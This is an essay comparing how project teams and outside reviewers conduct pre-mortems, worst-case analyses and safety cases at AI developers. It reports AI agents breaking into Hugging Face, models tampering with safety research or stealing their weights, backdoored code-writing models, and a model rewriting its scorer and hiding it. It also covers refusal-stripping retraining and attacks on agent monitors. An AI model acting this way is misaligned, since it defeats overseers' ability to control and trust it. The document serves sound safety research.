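# Whether outside reviewers produce better pre-mortem and worst-case analyses than project teams

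## Pre-mortems, red teams and worst-case analyses at AI developers

A pre-mortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. Companies that build advanced AI systems use this and similar methods when they decide whether to train or release a model. They can assign the analysis to the project team (the people who build the system or write the plan), to other employees, or to people from outside the company. The question is which group foresees more of what will actually go wrong, and whether anyone then acts on what they find.

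An assessment that understates a model's risks can lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while one that overstates them can leave very expensive computers idle. In August 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and nobody can withdraw. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the company's own study of how much harm an attacker could do with the model contributed to the decision to release it. A year later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days after that, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it cited this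 evidence, along with a July break-in by its own AI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, as grounds for a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on its largest planned run.

Nobody appears to have given a project team and a group of outsiders the same AI release and counted how many real failures each foresaw. The evidence comes instead from psychology experiments, hazard analysis in older industries, published reviews of AI developers' risk analyses, and the incidents of 2026.

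### Klein's procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for business and military projects. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the method briefly, and *The Pre-Mortem*, a US National Weather Service handout for forecasters, condenses the fuller account in his 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*. To see how it would work at an AI developer, suppose a company is about to release Tern, a fictional AI agent that fixes bugs in customers' software and can run commands on their servers.

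1. **Learn the plan.** Everyone in the room already knows which customers will get Tern, what it can touch on their machines and who will watch it.
2. **Assume a fiasco.** The leader looks into an imaginary crystal ball and announces that the launch was a complete and embarrassing disaster. The crystal ball was a cheap one, so it does not show the cause.
3. **Write reasons alone.** Each person spends three minutes listing why it happened, including things they would normally keep to themselves "for fear of being impolitic". One engineer writes that Tern wiped a customer's database because somebody left its test permissions switched on.
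4. **Read them out in turn.** The project manager starts with one reason, the next person adds a different one, and they keep going round until the lists run out. A facilitator puts everything on a whiteboard.
5. **Revise the plan.** The team deals at once with the two or three items that worry it most and books another meeting for the rest. It takes the list out again every three or four months to look for early signs of trouble.

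The whole thing takes about an hour.

Klein gives two reasons why a pre-mortem should work better than asking what could go wrong. The first is that people who assume their plan will work search half-heartedly for flaws, and announcing that it has failed removes that assumption. He cites a 1989 experiment on imagining that an event has already happened. The second is that people may keep the flaws they notice to themselves. Patty McDermott, writing for the research organisation MITRE, describes a 2022 masterclass at which Klein let the audience study the agenda and then asked for comments. Nobody offered any. When he asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up, including McDermott's.

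Something similar happened in a session Klein describes, on software for military air-campaign planners. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting wrote during the pre-mortem that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The algorithm's developers had already built a faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. This is an anecdote chosen by the method's inventor, so it cannot establish how often pre-mortems work. It does illustrate the kind of failure they suit, one that somebody in the room already partly knows about. Participants won't list a failure that lies outside everyone's experience, however safe they feel speaking up.

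According to the National Weather Service handout, Klein considered the pre-mortem more effective than red teams, which "are outsiders and eat up resources" and therefore seldom meet repeatedly. His comparison concerns resources as much as insight, and he made it before anyone had an AI model to release.

### Five exercises on one release

Tern's developer could also run four other exercises before or after the launch. They overlap in practice, but each is meant to answer a different question and produces a different output.

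| Exercise | The question for Tern | What the developer has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem | The launch has failed. Why? | A list of causes and a revised launch plan |
| Worst-case analysis | What is the most harmful outcome that Tern could plausibly produce? | A description or measurement of that outcome, such as how well Tern attacks a test network once someone has retrained it for the purpose |
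| Red team | Can we make Tern misbehave, or get past its safeguards? | Attacks that work, and the weaknesses behind them |
| Safety case | Why is Tern safe enough for this use? | A structured argument with evidence for each step |
| Risk report | How much risk do our systems pose, and why? | A written assessment of models, threats and safeguards together |

The gpt-oss study shows how much narrower a worst-case analysis is than a pre-mortem. Wallace and colleagues took the role of an attacker with machine-learning skill, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but could not build its equal from scratch. One round of extra training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the researchers then trained it further to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. Overall, the retrained model still fell short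 of o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" danger threshold.

The result was a measured ceiling for two kinds of harm and one kind of attacker. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed the method, noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider attackers with more resources than the company's definition allowed. The analysis would not cover a biology start-up that did major retraining and then released the result for others to build on. A worst case is therefore only the worst within the assumptions somebody chose. Choosing them takes the same sort of imagination as a pre-mortem, and careful measurement afterwards will not correct a mistake made at that stage.

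*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes attacks on the model alone from a "macro-level" exercise that covers a system from inception to retirement. For Tern, a team attacking only the model would try to trick it into deleting files, while a team doing the macro-level exercise would also ask whether busy customers will give Tern an administrator's password to save time. The paper also recommends holding pre-mortems before model development begins, when the plan is still easy to change.

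A safety case shifts the burden to the developer, who has to argue that things will go right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes three usual lines of argument. Tern's developer could argue that the agent is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it even if it were able, or that it is unlikely to try. A good pre-mortem would list the objections that such an argument has to answer.

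Risk reports are the newest of the five. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to publishing one every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances (Anthropic, 2026).

### What developers do today

The public documents describe more testing than imagining what could go wrong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes threat modelling as repeatedly identifying, analysing and quantifying threats, usually with specialists in the relevant field. The specialists might conclude, for instance, that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would get stuck on laboratory technique. The developer then tests whether its model removes that obstacle. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* recommends that developers attack their own products with both hostile and innocent-looking queries, partly to help decide whether to launch.

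Most of this work starts from the company's existing list of dangers. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers, which set out how each company will handle catastrophic risk. None of the frameworks included a commitment to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and all twelve scored between 0 and 10% on that point. Meta's came closest to a pre-mortem, because it starts from a catastrophic outcome and maps the sequences of steps by which a system could cause it. The scores cover only written public commitments, and a company may well do more in private.

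*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies a related gap in many company frameworks. They deal mainly with what a model can do and how it tends to behave, which can hide risks that come from its settings, who has access to it and what people connect it to. For example, a test of Tern's hacking skill would not reveal the risk from the careless administrator.

No AI developer seems to have published a pre-mortem, in Klein's sense, of its own release. The closest public evidence is in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which quotes an OpenAI spokesperson responding to Axios in October 2026. The spokesperson said the company runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. According to the Axios story, which Ya Libnan republished as *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), the planning at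 several companies includes red-teaming for worst cases but concentrates on educating members of Congress after a disaster. Anthropic declined to comment. Rehearsing the aftermath of a catastrophe is sensible, but it doesn't show a developer why its own launch would cause one.

The lack of published examples is weak evidence that developers don't hold pre-mortems. A one-hour meeting produces few written records, and a company would prefer to keep private a frank list of ways its product might hurt people.

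In October 2026, outside researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center released what they called a pre-mortem of a major AI-enabled terrorist attack, meaning one with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. In the Harvard Gazette interview *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper, a co-author of the paper, predicted that the cause would probably be either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or one whose weights anyone can download. The researchers had no plan of their own to revise, so they had to leave the last step of Klein's method to others. They hoped to help prevent the attack or, failing that, to make the debate after it better informed.

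### Who counts as an outsider

This section compares three kinds of reviewer. The project team builds the system or writes the plan under review. An internal independent reviewer works for the same organisation but did not build the system or write the plan. An outside reviewer is a person or body that the developer does not employ, regardless of any access or payment it receives.

The line between reviewers and the project team is easy to blur inside a company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. A member of the advisory group who also directs work on Tern belongs to Tern's project team, regardless of the organisation chart. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal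 audit function*, argues for a more independent body that would give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks and take reports from whistleblowers, but warns that senior managers can capture it.

Reorganisations can also change how independent internal reviewers are from project teams. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which judged whether models posed catastrophic risks, and moved senior staff into other teams. The company denied it. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said the research leaders for each area of risk all reported to the head of safety. Whichever account is right, an employee's independence depends on whom they report to, and management can change that.

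Reviewers can also be outsiders to different degrees, depending on at least four things: who employs them, who pays them, what the developer lets them see, and how much they have already dealt with the company. METR is a useful example because its relationship to developers has varied. Developers do not employ it, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give it access and free use of their models. It evaluated several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without the company's involvement.

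METR's review of gpt-oss was much less independent of the developer. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR says its conclusions did not change.

METR's *Updates* record even closer involvement. One of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and in October METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Someone who spends three weeks on a company's internal systems learns things that no stranger could know, and presumably also gets to know the people who built them. It is hard to tell from the published summaries whether that familiarity makes the reviewer less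 independent.

Outside reviewers can get more access without losing editorial independence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier reviews had allowed. Who picks the reviewer also matters. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, can request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers.

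### What would make one analysis better than another

"Better" can mean at least four things here, and a reviewer may do well on one and badly on another.

Coverage is the share of the real ways a project can fail that an analysis names. If ten distinct things go wrong with Tern in its first year and the pre-mortem listed six of them, its coverage was 60%. Because nobody knows all ten in advance, researchers can wait for the failures to happen, plant known flaws for reviewers to find, or pool everyone's lists and use the total as a proxy for the full set. The pooled list leaves out any failure that everybody missed.

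Calibration is how well stated likelihoods match how often things happen. If a well-calibrated reviewer gives each of twenty possible failures a 10% chance, about two should occur. OpenAI researchers have built a method that allows this kind of check. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, they take real, anonymised conversations with an older model, have the unreleased model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at any real usage data. Across four models, the method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would rise or fall 92% of the time, against 54% for standard tests, counting only the kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed markedly. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, but anyone with the usage data can check both if the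 predictions were recorded before release. Estimates for rare catastrophes can't be checked this way, because if a reviewer puts the chance of a disaster at one in a thousand and it doesn't happen, that is almost no evidence of how well calibrated the reviewer is.

Candour is willingness to disclose a known or suspected failure to the public or to those who can act on it. It is easy to confuse with coverage, because a list of failures doesn't show whether a missing one was overlooked or withheld. Adding people with different expertise helps with coverage, while candour needs a setting where people risk less by speaking up, which Klein set out to create. Klein's show of hands was a crude way to distinguish failures nobody had thought of from those somebody had kept quiet about.

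The last measure is whether the analysis led the company to delay, redesign or cancel anything. In the gpt-oss case, METR made 17 recommendations and OpenAI reported adopting 9, so the review changed the study. But METR did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights, so it influenced the release only through an analysis that OpenAI's own staff carried out. An analysis can also do harm if it leads the company to scrap a useful product over a danger that did not exist.

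Length alone does not improve a score on any of these measures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a rule for sorting records of AI sessions that went badly. Two incidents belong to the same failure mode if the same specific fix would detect or prevent both. "Be more careful" does not count as a fix. The rule works just as well on predictions. "Tern deletes a database", "Tern deletes a backup" and "Tern deletes the logs" count as one failure mode if a single limit on Tern's permissions would prevent all three.

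Suppose that outsiders give Tern's developer a list of forty possible failures and the project team gives it a list of nine. Under the same-fix rule, the outsiders' forty count as twelve, of which four come true. The team's nine are all distinct, and six come true. If ten failures occur that year, the outsiders predicted 40% of them and the team 60%. Engineers also worked on eight problems from the outsiders' list that never arose, compared with three from the team's. These numbers are invented, and the result could as easily favour the outsiders. Counting also gives a billing error and a wiped database equal weight, so the list with poorer coverage might still contain the one failure that mattered. And since Klein's procedure has the team fix only two or three items straight away, a danger listed thirty-first may get no attention until after the launch.

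## Three views on who should imagine the failures

Nearly everyone in this dispute thinks that project teams and outsiders should share the work of imagining failures. The reviewers who argue for outside scrutiny still want the developer to write its own safety case, and the Anthropic researcher whose experience best supports the project team was glad to have outsiders check the work. They disagree about who is likely to notice a failure in the first place and how far a developer can rely on its own people to do so.

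### Outsiders and the aim of proving a system unsafe

Six reviewers from outside Google DeepMind examined the company's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) report doubts about what that argument covered and explain why they think a developer needs outside reviewers. People who write a safety case for their own product have an incentive to reach the convenient answer. They are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and discount the rest. They may also have lived with a weakness for so long that it seems normal.

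Suppose Tern's engineers set up a shared administrator password in their first week, intending to replace it. It worries everyone at first, but a year later they are used to logging in with it, and none of them would think to mention it in a pre-mortem. A newcomer would probably ask about it on the first morning.

Barrett and colleagues began their review by trying to show that the system was *not* safe to deploy, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT. They consider it a powerful way to counter the bias of a safety case's creators. In a July 2020 talk, recounted in *All we can do is find problems* (2020), Leveson argued that hazard analysis (the systematic search for ways a system could do harm) can find problems but cannot prove that there are none. Tern could get through a thousand sessions without deleting anything it shouldn't and still wipe a database in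 the next one.

An engineer therefore cannot prove Tern safe, and one who tries will be tempted to settle for more clean sessions, which are easy to get. Proving Tern unsafe is possible, because one wiped database would be enough. An engineer with that goal would naturally look at conditions the thousand sessions did not cover, such as a server where somebody left the test permissions on. Leveson told her audience that the general problem is to give people the right psychological goal, and that the goal should not be confirmation.

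This reasoning doesn't depend on who employs the engineer. Klein's pre-mortem uses a similar technique with the project team. Leveson also wants engineers to work out safety requirements while they are still designing the system, and she is sceptical of evaluations that come afterwards, which is when outsiders usually arrive. Her argument favours outsiders only if we also assume that people who want a launch to go ahead can't wholeheartedly try to prove that it shouldn't. That is plausible of an engineer whose promotion depends on Tern, but less so of the colleague who will be called at night when it breaks.

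An outside review can be worth having even when it finds nothing new, because it gives other people a reason to trust the result. Barrett and colleagues make this point, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic says it wants outside reviewers' judgements to carry weight with the public and its own employees, so it looks for reviewers with reputational or other incentives to be candid. It excludes organisations with a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers who have one or who have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. METR, the evaluator that reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study, has used its independence to criticise Anthropic's methods in public. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for instance, recommended a larger sample and better answer options for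 Anthropic's surveys of how its staff use its models.

The best reply to the outsiders comes from a February 2014 mailing-list debate about safety cases among Leveson and other safety engineers. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), by one of the participants, says that some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the argument for their safety is badly flawed. A sceptic who infers from a bad argument that the system is dangerous will often be wrong. An outsider who refutes Tern's safety case may only have shown that Tern's engineers write badly, and it takes knowledge of Tern to tell whether the system itself is dangerous.

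Outsiders often lack that knowledge. Barrett and colleagues could not tell from the public documents whether Google had used its safety case to decide on a release or written it only as research. More discussion might resolve some objections. After two teams reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by its own models, the company said that the people who wrote it largely agreed with the reviews but thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements.

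Outsiders are free of the developer's incentives, but they still have a stake, and their own incentives favour raising the alarm. A reviewer who wrongly delays Tern loses little, while one who wrongly clears it may permanently damage their reputation.

### The people who know the plan

Klein favors the project team because someone on it often already knows what will go wrong, like the developers who had quietly built a faster version of a slow algorithm. Experience in older industries partly supports this. In its list of common factors in accidents, MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* notes that people had detected unsafe conditions before the loss in "a surprisingly large number" of cases. If AI developers are similar, the easiest way to learn about the next failure is to ask the staff.

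A second reason to ask them, from the same list, is that a large percentage of major accidents follow a change in the system or in how people operate it. On Tuesday, somebody raised the limit on how many servers Tern can touch at once. Tern's engineers know about this change, but a reviewer working from documents the company sent in the spring does not.

The most detailed evidence from an AI developer is *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, by Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman (2025). It describes how his colleagues assessed the risk that the model Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through sabotage, for example by tampering with safety research or stealing its own weights. Anthropic had worked on such safety arguments for more than two years, and its researchers had written detailed safety cases for hypothetical future models. They expected to base the real one on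 three separate arguments: that the model was incapable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of committing any, and that the company would catch it if it tried.

The plan failed once the team had to write about a real model. The model was already capable enough to do a fair amount of harm if no one monitored it. Bowman was fairly sure that it had no hidden malign intentions, but he could not rule out that some odd situation would occasionally make it act out of character. The monitoring also had gaps, and he thought no leading developer had all the infrastructure needed for a really compelling argument. The team instead defended a few dozen smaller claims and showed how they were relevant to nine risk pathways.

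The earlier exercises missed this because they used a hypothetical company, which has whatever monitoring its author gives it. Bowman's team was studying a real company with particular people on call, and it spent most of its last several months finding out who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how quickly that person would respond. To find out, the team talked to hundreds of people. It also discovered a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking, and two or three of the nine pathways depended on that problem.

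An outside reviewer would not have known which hundreds of people to ask and could not have fixed the permissions. Bowman valued the exercise partly because it produced plans for improving safeguards, by showing which neglected piece of security or research would strengthen the argument most. A project team can start on that work right away, while an outside reviewer can only recommend it.

Yet the permissions problem is weaker evidence for the project team than it first appears. Nobody had been tracking it, presumably including the people who set up the files. Some employees found it because Anthropic gave them six months and the right to ask everyone else awkward questions. Bowman attributes the finding to working with a real deployment, and an outsider with the same time and permission might have found the flaw too, though few developers would grant an outsider either. The oil and gas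 example is also mixed evidence, because a project team's knowledge can prevent failures only if someone shares it with a person who can act. The MIT Energy Initiative lists those early detections under flawed communication and reporting, since the accidents happened anyway.

Confirmation bias also remains a problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) defend safety cases against some criticisms, such as the charge that engineers only ever write them at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. At Anthropic, it could have affected the choice of pathways. Bowman says that the team kept refining its list of nine until it felt reasonably confident that ruling those out would rule out sabotage in general. A team can feel confident in a list because the list is complete or because they have spent months working on it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that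 outsiders draw up their own list of risk pathways before they look at the developer's, so that they aren't influenced by it.

### Access without authorship

Internal independent reviewers are meant to combine the advantages of both groups. They can read the private documents and question the engineers, but they have no work of their own to defend. The best-known example is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety work.

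Evan Hubinger, who was leading the team, described its work in a talk, *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*. Other employees test the models and build the safeguards. As a "second line of defense", Hubinger's team then reads their reports, looks for holes and gives an opinion on what might go wrong. The final decision is made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy.

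Hubinger's team also does research, much of which involves training models to misbehave in the ways it worries about, just as biologists give mice a disease in order to study it. In one study, the team produced models that inserted dangerous vulnerabilities into code when it appeared to be the following year, and the usual safety training did not remove this behavior. The team can use such models to test a safety case, because an argument that would also have passed a deliberately corrupted model is flawed. If nobody manages to write a good safety case for a very advanced system, Hubinger thinks these models could provide the concrete evidence needed to justify a pause.

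Very few outsiders could carry out this kind of worst-case analysis on a company's private models, because it involves retraining them. The work is also far from complete. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger said the team wanted good examples of every threat that Anthropic's safety case would have to withstand. He did not yet consider its examples good enough for either of the two threats it had studied most, which were models that deceive their trainers and models that cheat to get a higher score.

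The interview also contains a little evidence about the team's candour. In the cheating study, the researchers trained a model on mild forms of misbehaviour, such as flattery, and tested whether it would go on to rewrite the program that scored it and hide the change. They fixed the test in advance and did not adjust it afterwards, so that they could not steer the result towards what they expected. The model did this in 5 of 10,000 trials, compared with none in roughly 100,000 without the earlier training. Hubinger called the outcome somewhat more reassuring than the team had anticipated. People whose job is to find danger had reported less of it than they expected, although reassuring news is also easy to deliver to an employer.

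Anthropic's policy has provided for internal review since October 2024, and Hubinger described carrying it out as one of the team's core responsibilities. In May 2025 Anthropic promised to seek feedback from "internal teams with visibility into the relevant activities", mainly to improve its future methods and only in some circumstances to inform the decision at hand. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic promises to seek comprehensive internal feedback on every risk report, focused on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the feedback before they approve the report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it afterwards.

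The newer policy keeps the internal review and, as written, brings the criticism closer to the decision. But it does not require the people giving feedback to be independent of the authors. Neither version names the Stress-Testing team, so Anthropic could give the task to someone else without breaking its policy. The team was still at work in 2026, though. METR (2026) received a draft of the team's review of a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and in April Anthropic let the team read passages it had removed from the public risk report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview.

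Critics of internal review point out that internal reviewers still work for the company. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) approve of the new risk reports on balance. But they complain that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and so will be "grading its own homework" until outside review becomes routine. They wrote this before Anthropic gave its Trust the power to request such reviews.

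Williams and Freund also describe an incentive that would affect everyone at Anthropic. Under the earlier policy, declaring that a model had reached a danger threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. (Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy.) An internal reviewer who did not write the report still works for the company that would have faced those consequences. A reviewer who holds Anthropic shares would also fail the independence test the company applies to outsiders.

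Shared assumptions may matter more than money. Anthropic's policy rests partly on the belief that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. People who reject that belief are unlikely to apply for a job there. A reviewer who accepts it might be excellent at finding flaws in a risk report but never ask whether the company should be building the model. An outsider might start with that question, but nobody can settle it by reading the report, and a reviewer who keeps returning to it might miss a problem with the file permissions.

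### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about how much worse it is to miss a disaster than to raise a false alarm, rather than about reviewers. Suppose each warning about Tern leads to a delay costing $1 million, the delay always lets the company fix whatever was wrong, and one warning in fifty is correct. If the disaster would have cost $100 million, fifty delays cost $50 million and prevent $100 million in damage. If it would have cost $20 million, the same delays cost $30 million more than they save. In general, a delay is worth it when the chance that the warning is right, multiplied by the cost of the disaster, exceeds the cost of the delay. Two people could agree about how often outsiders are right and still disagree about whether to listen to them, because one is thinking of a wiped database and the other of a pandemic.

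They may also disagree about how much a good procedure can do. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an email to the safety engineers' mailing list, Leveson (2014) claimed that a specific process people must follow "is not subject to confirmation bias", because they no longer choose which information to give the regulator. If she is right, a project team with the right procedure needs outsiders much less. Another member of the list, summing up the debate in *Fwd: NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, replied that all safety work needs strong review, and took Leveson to mean that strict rules reduce the effort it requires. That more modest claim is easier to believe. A rule can make Tern's engineers list ten causes of failure, but it can't supply one that none of them has thought of, and somebody still has to decide which causes are worth fixing.

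Procedure matters for outside reviewers too. Barrett and colleagues worry about groupthink among reviewers, and recommend that each reviewer assess the risks alone before the group discusses them. Klein uses the same order with project teams, whose members each write down their reasons for the imagined failure before reading them out.

How much outside reviewers add to coverage depends on how far their list overlaps with the team's. In the invented example of Tern's first year, the project team foresaw six of the ten failures and the outsiders foresaw four. If the outsiders' four were all among the team's six, paying them added nothing to the list. If they were the other four, the two groups together foresaw every failure. Anthropic's plans contain a hint about one kind of failure, the jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic wants its internal attackers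 to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants combined in its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. It would probably not set that target if it thought outsiders had little to add.

A developer can give outside reviewers much of the information an internal reviewer would have. For its review of the 2025 sabotage report, METR (2025) received an unredacted copy, other internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. But Bowman recalls that it took several attempts to work out what METR should ask for, and an outsider who doesn't know that a system exists can't ask who monitors it. Access can also reduce independence. METR's documents included a draft of the Stress-Testing team's own review, which would have saved METR time but also shown it where other people had already looked. Barrett and colleagues would rather have reviewers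 form their own view first. With enough time, a reviewer could do both by writing a list of failures before opening the developer's files and revising it afterwards.

The last disagreement is about candour, where the project team's knowledge may help least. An engineer who knows how Tern will fail has to tell a manager who wants to launch it. Outside reviewers have less to lose by being blunt, depending on who pays them and what they have agreed to keep confidential. Under Anthropic's policy, they may publish any concern that does not reveal confidential information. Employees have some protection too, because the company promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that would discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. The policy calls for a public report from outside reviewers but does not require anyone to publish the internal feedback. Anthropic chose to publish the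 Stress-Testing team's review in 2025.

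## Whether outsiders judge risk more accurately or only more pessimistically

Outside reviewers are probably more pessimistic than the people who built a system, because they lose more by clearing a dangerous system than by delaying a safe one. This pessimism makes their judgements more accurate only if the project team was too optimistic. A reviewer who is equally pessimistic about every plan also can't identify which ones are riskier.

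Suppose three parts of Tern's launch take 4, 8 and 12 weeks. The engineers had predicted 2, 6 and 10 weeks, and an outsider who knows little about the project had guessed 8 for each. The outsider was right on average, while the engineers were two weeks too optimistic. But the average size of the outsider's errors was larger (two and two-thirds weeks, against two), and only the engineers knew which part would take longest. Adding two weeks to each of the engineers' predictions would have made them all correct, and that adjustment requires no knowledge of software.

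Researchers therefore measure three things separately. *Bias* is the average error, with early and late misses offsetting each other. *Absolute error* is the average size of a miss in either direction. *Correlation* is the degree to which predictions rise and fall with outcomes. The outsider in the example had no bias, a large absolute error and no correlation.

Most of the good evidence on these measures concerns dates and budgets, because anyone can check them afterwards. People who are good at predicting a late launch may be bad at predicting a catastrophe. Still, if outsiders are no better than insiders at judging when someone will finish a piece of homework, it would be odd to assume they are better at harder questions.

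### The planning fallacy

In 1957 planners expected the Sydney Opera House to open in early 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at a cost of $102 million. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term *planning fallacy* for people's confidence that their own project will go as planned, even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Backward planning* summarises later research, which found that people underestimate how long they will take over many kinds of personal, academic and office work.

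Someone estimating when a product will be ready can work through the remaining steps or look up how long the last five launches took. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people mostly work through the steps for their own projects and neglect the record. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) tested this in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, a series of studies with Canadian students.

In one study, 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis estimated when they would hand it in. Their best guess averaged 34 days, but they took an average of 56, leaving out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The students also gave a date assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could. That estimate averaged 49 days, and just over half of the students missed even that date.

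The worst-case dates were less biased than the best guesses but no more accurate, since both were typically off by about 23 days. The best guesses were also informative, because students who predicted a later date tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). Like Tern's engineers, the students knew a good deal about their own projects, but about 70% of them took longer than their best guess.

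In another study, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. One group only predicted when they would finish. They predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work, but this made no difference. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. A third group had to work out when they would finish if they kept to their usual habits, and write a plausible story, based on experience, of how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

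So people can lose their optimistic bias without an outsider. But they didn't become more accurate, since the typical miss in the last group was 1.9 days, compared with 1.8 for those who had simply guessed. The bias disappeared only on average, because some students had become too pessimistic and their errors offset those of students who were still too optimistic.

Surprisingly, remembering the past had no effect on its own. Buehler and colleagues favour the explanation that people excuse their earlier delays. Students who finished late attributed this to causes that were more temporary and more specific to the task than those given by students who finished on time. An engineer who blames last year's outage on a contractor who has since left has no reason to expect another one. The researchers admit that the excuses might sometimes be true, since people with settled lives may both finish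 on time and be right that nothing unusual happened.

### Predicting somebody else's work

Buehler and colleagues then recruited 123 observers to predict when students from the unprompted group would finish the tutorial. Three observers judged each student, and all three saw the student's deadline and prediction. One also read what the student had been thinking while making the prediction, another saw how close to the deadline the student usually finished, and the third got both.

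| | Students predicting for themselves | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Bias | 1.3 days too early | 1.7 days too late |
| Typical miss | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |

The observers avoided the students' bias but had a different one. Their typical error was larger than the students', though the difference could be due to chance, and their predictions distinguished quick finishers from slow ones about as well as the students' own did. This is the experiment's most direct evidence on whether outsiders judge more accurately, and it doesn't favour them.

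The observers did consider relevant information. Nearly half mentioned the student's track record, compared with one student in forty-one. They were also about four times as likely as the students to mention something that might go wrong. Buehler and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the students were planning how to finish, while the observers had to judge whether a prediction was credible. Leveson makes a similar point about giving engineers the right goal. The difference in tasks would also explain why observers who saw only the student's hopeful thoughts, and no track record, still predicted 8.0 days.

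The track record was misleading. The students said they usually finished about a day before a deadline, but they finished this tutorial much earlier, so observers who relied on the record were too pessimistic. Buehler and colleagues expect observers to be too optimistic when a project goes worse than the person's past ones. An AI developer's record may be especially misleading in this way, since a new model can differ from the last one in exactly the ability that causes the trouble. Ten launches without a wiped database aren't reassuring about an eleventh if Tern has just learned to do something earlier versions couldn't.

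The observers' dates were still better for some purposes. About two-thirds of the students had finished by the date an observer gave, while 29% had finished by the date they gave themselves. A customer who has to arrange cover for the day Tern goes live would prefer the observer's date, since a few idle days do little harm.

Because the two groups erred in opposite directions, the midpoint between the students' average of 5.5 days and the observers' 8.5 is 7.0, close to the true 6.8. These are group averages, so they don't prove that averaging the two estimates would have helped with any particular student. But they suggest that outsiders who are no more accurate than insiders can still be useful if they make different mistakes.

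### Who takes a worst case seriously

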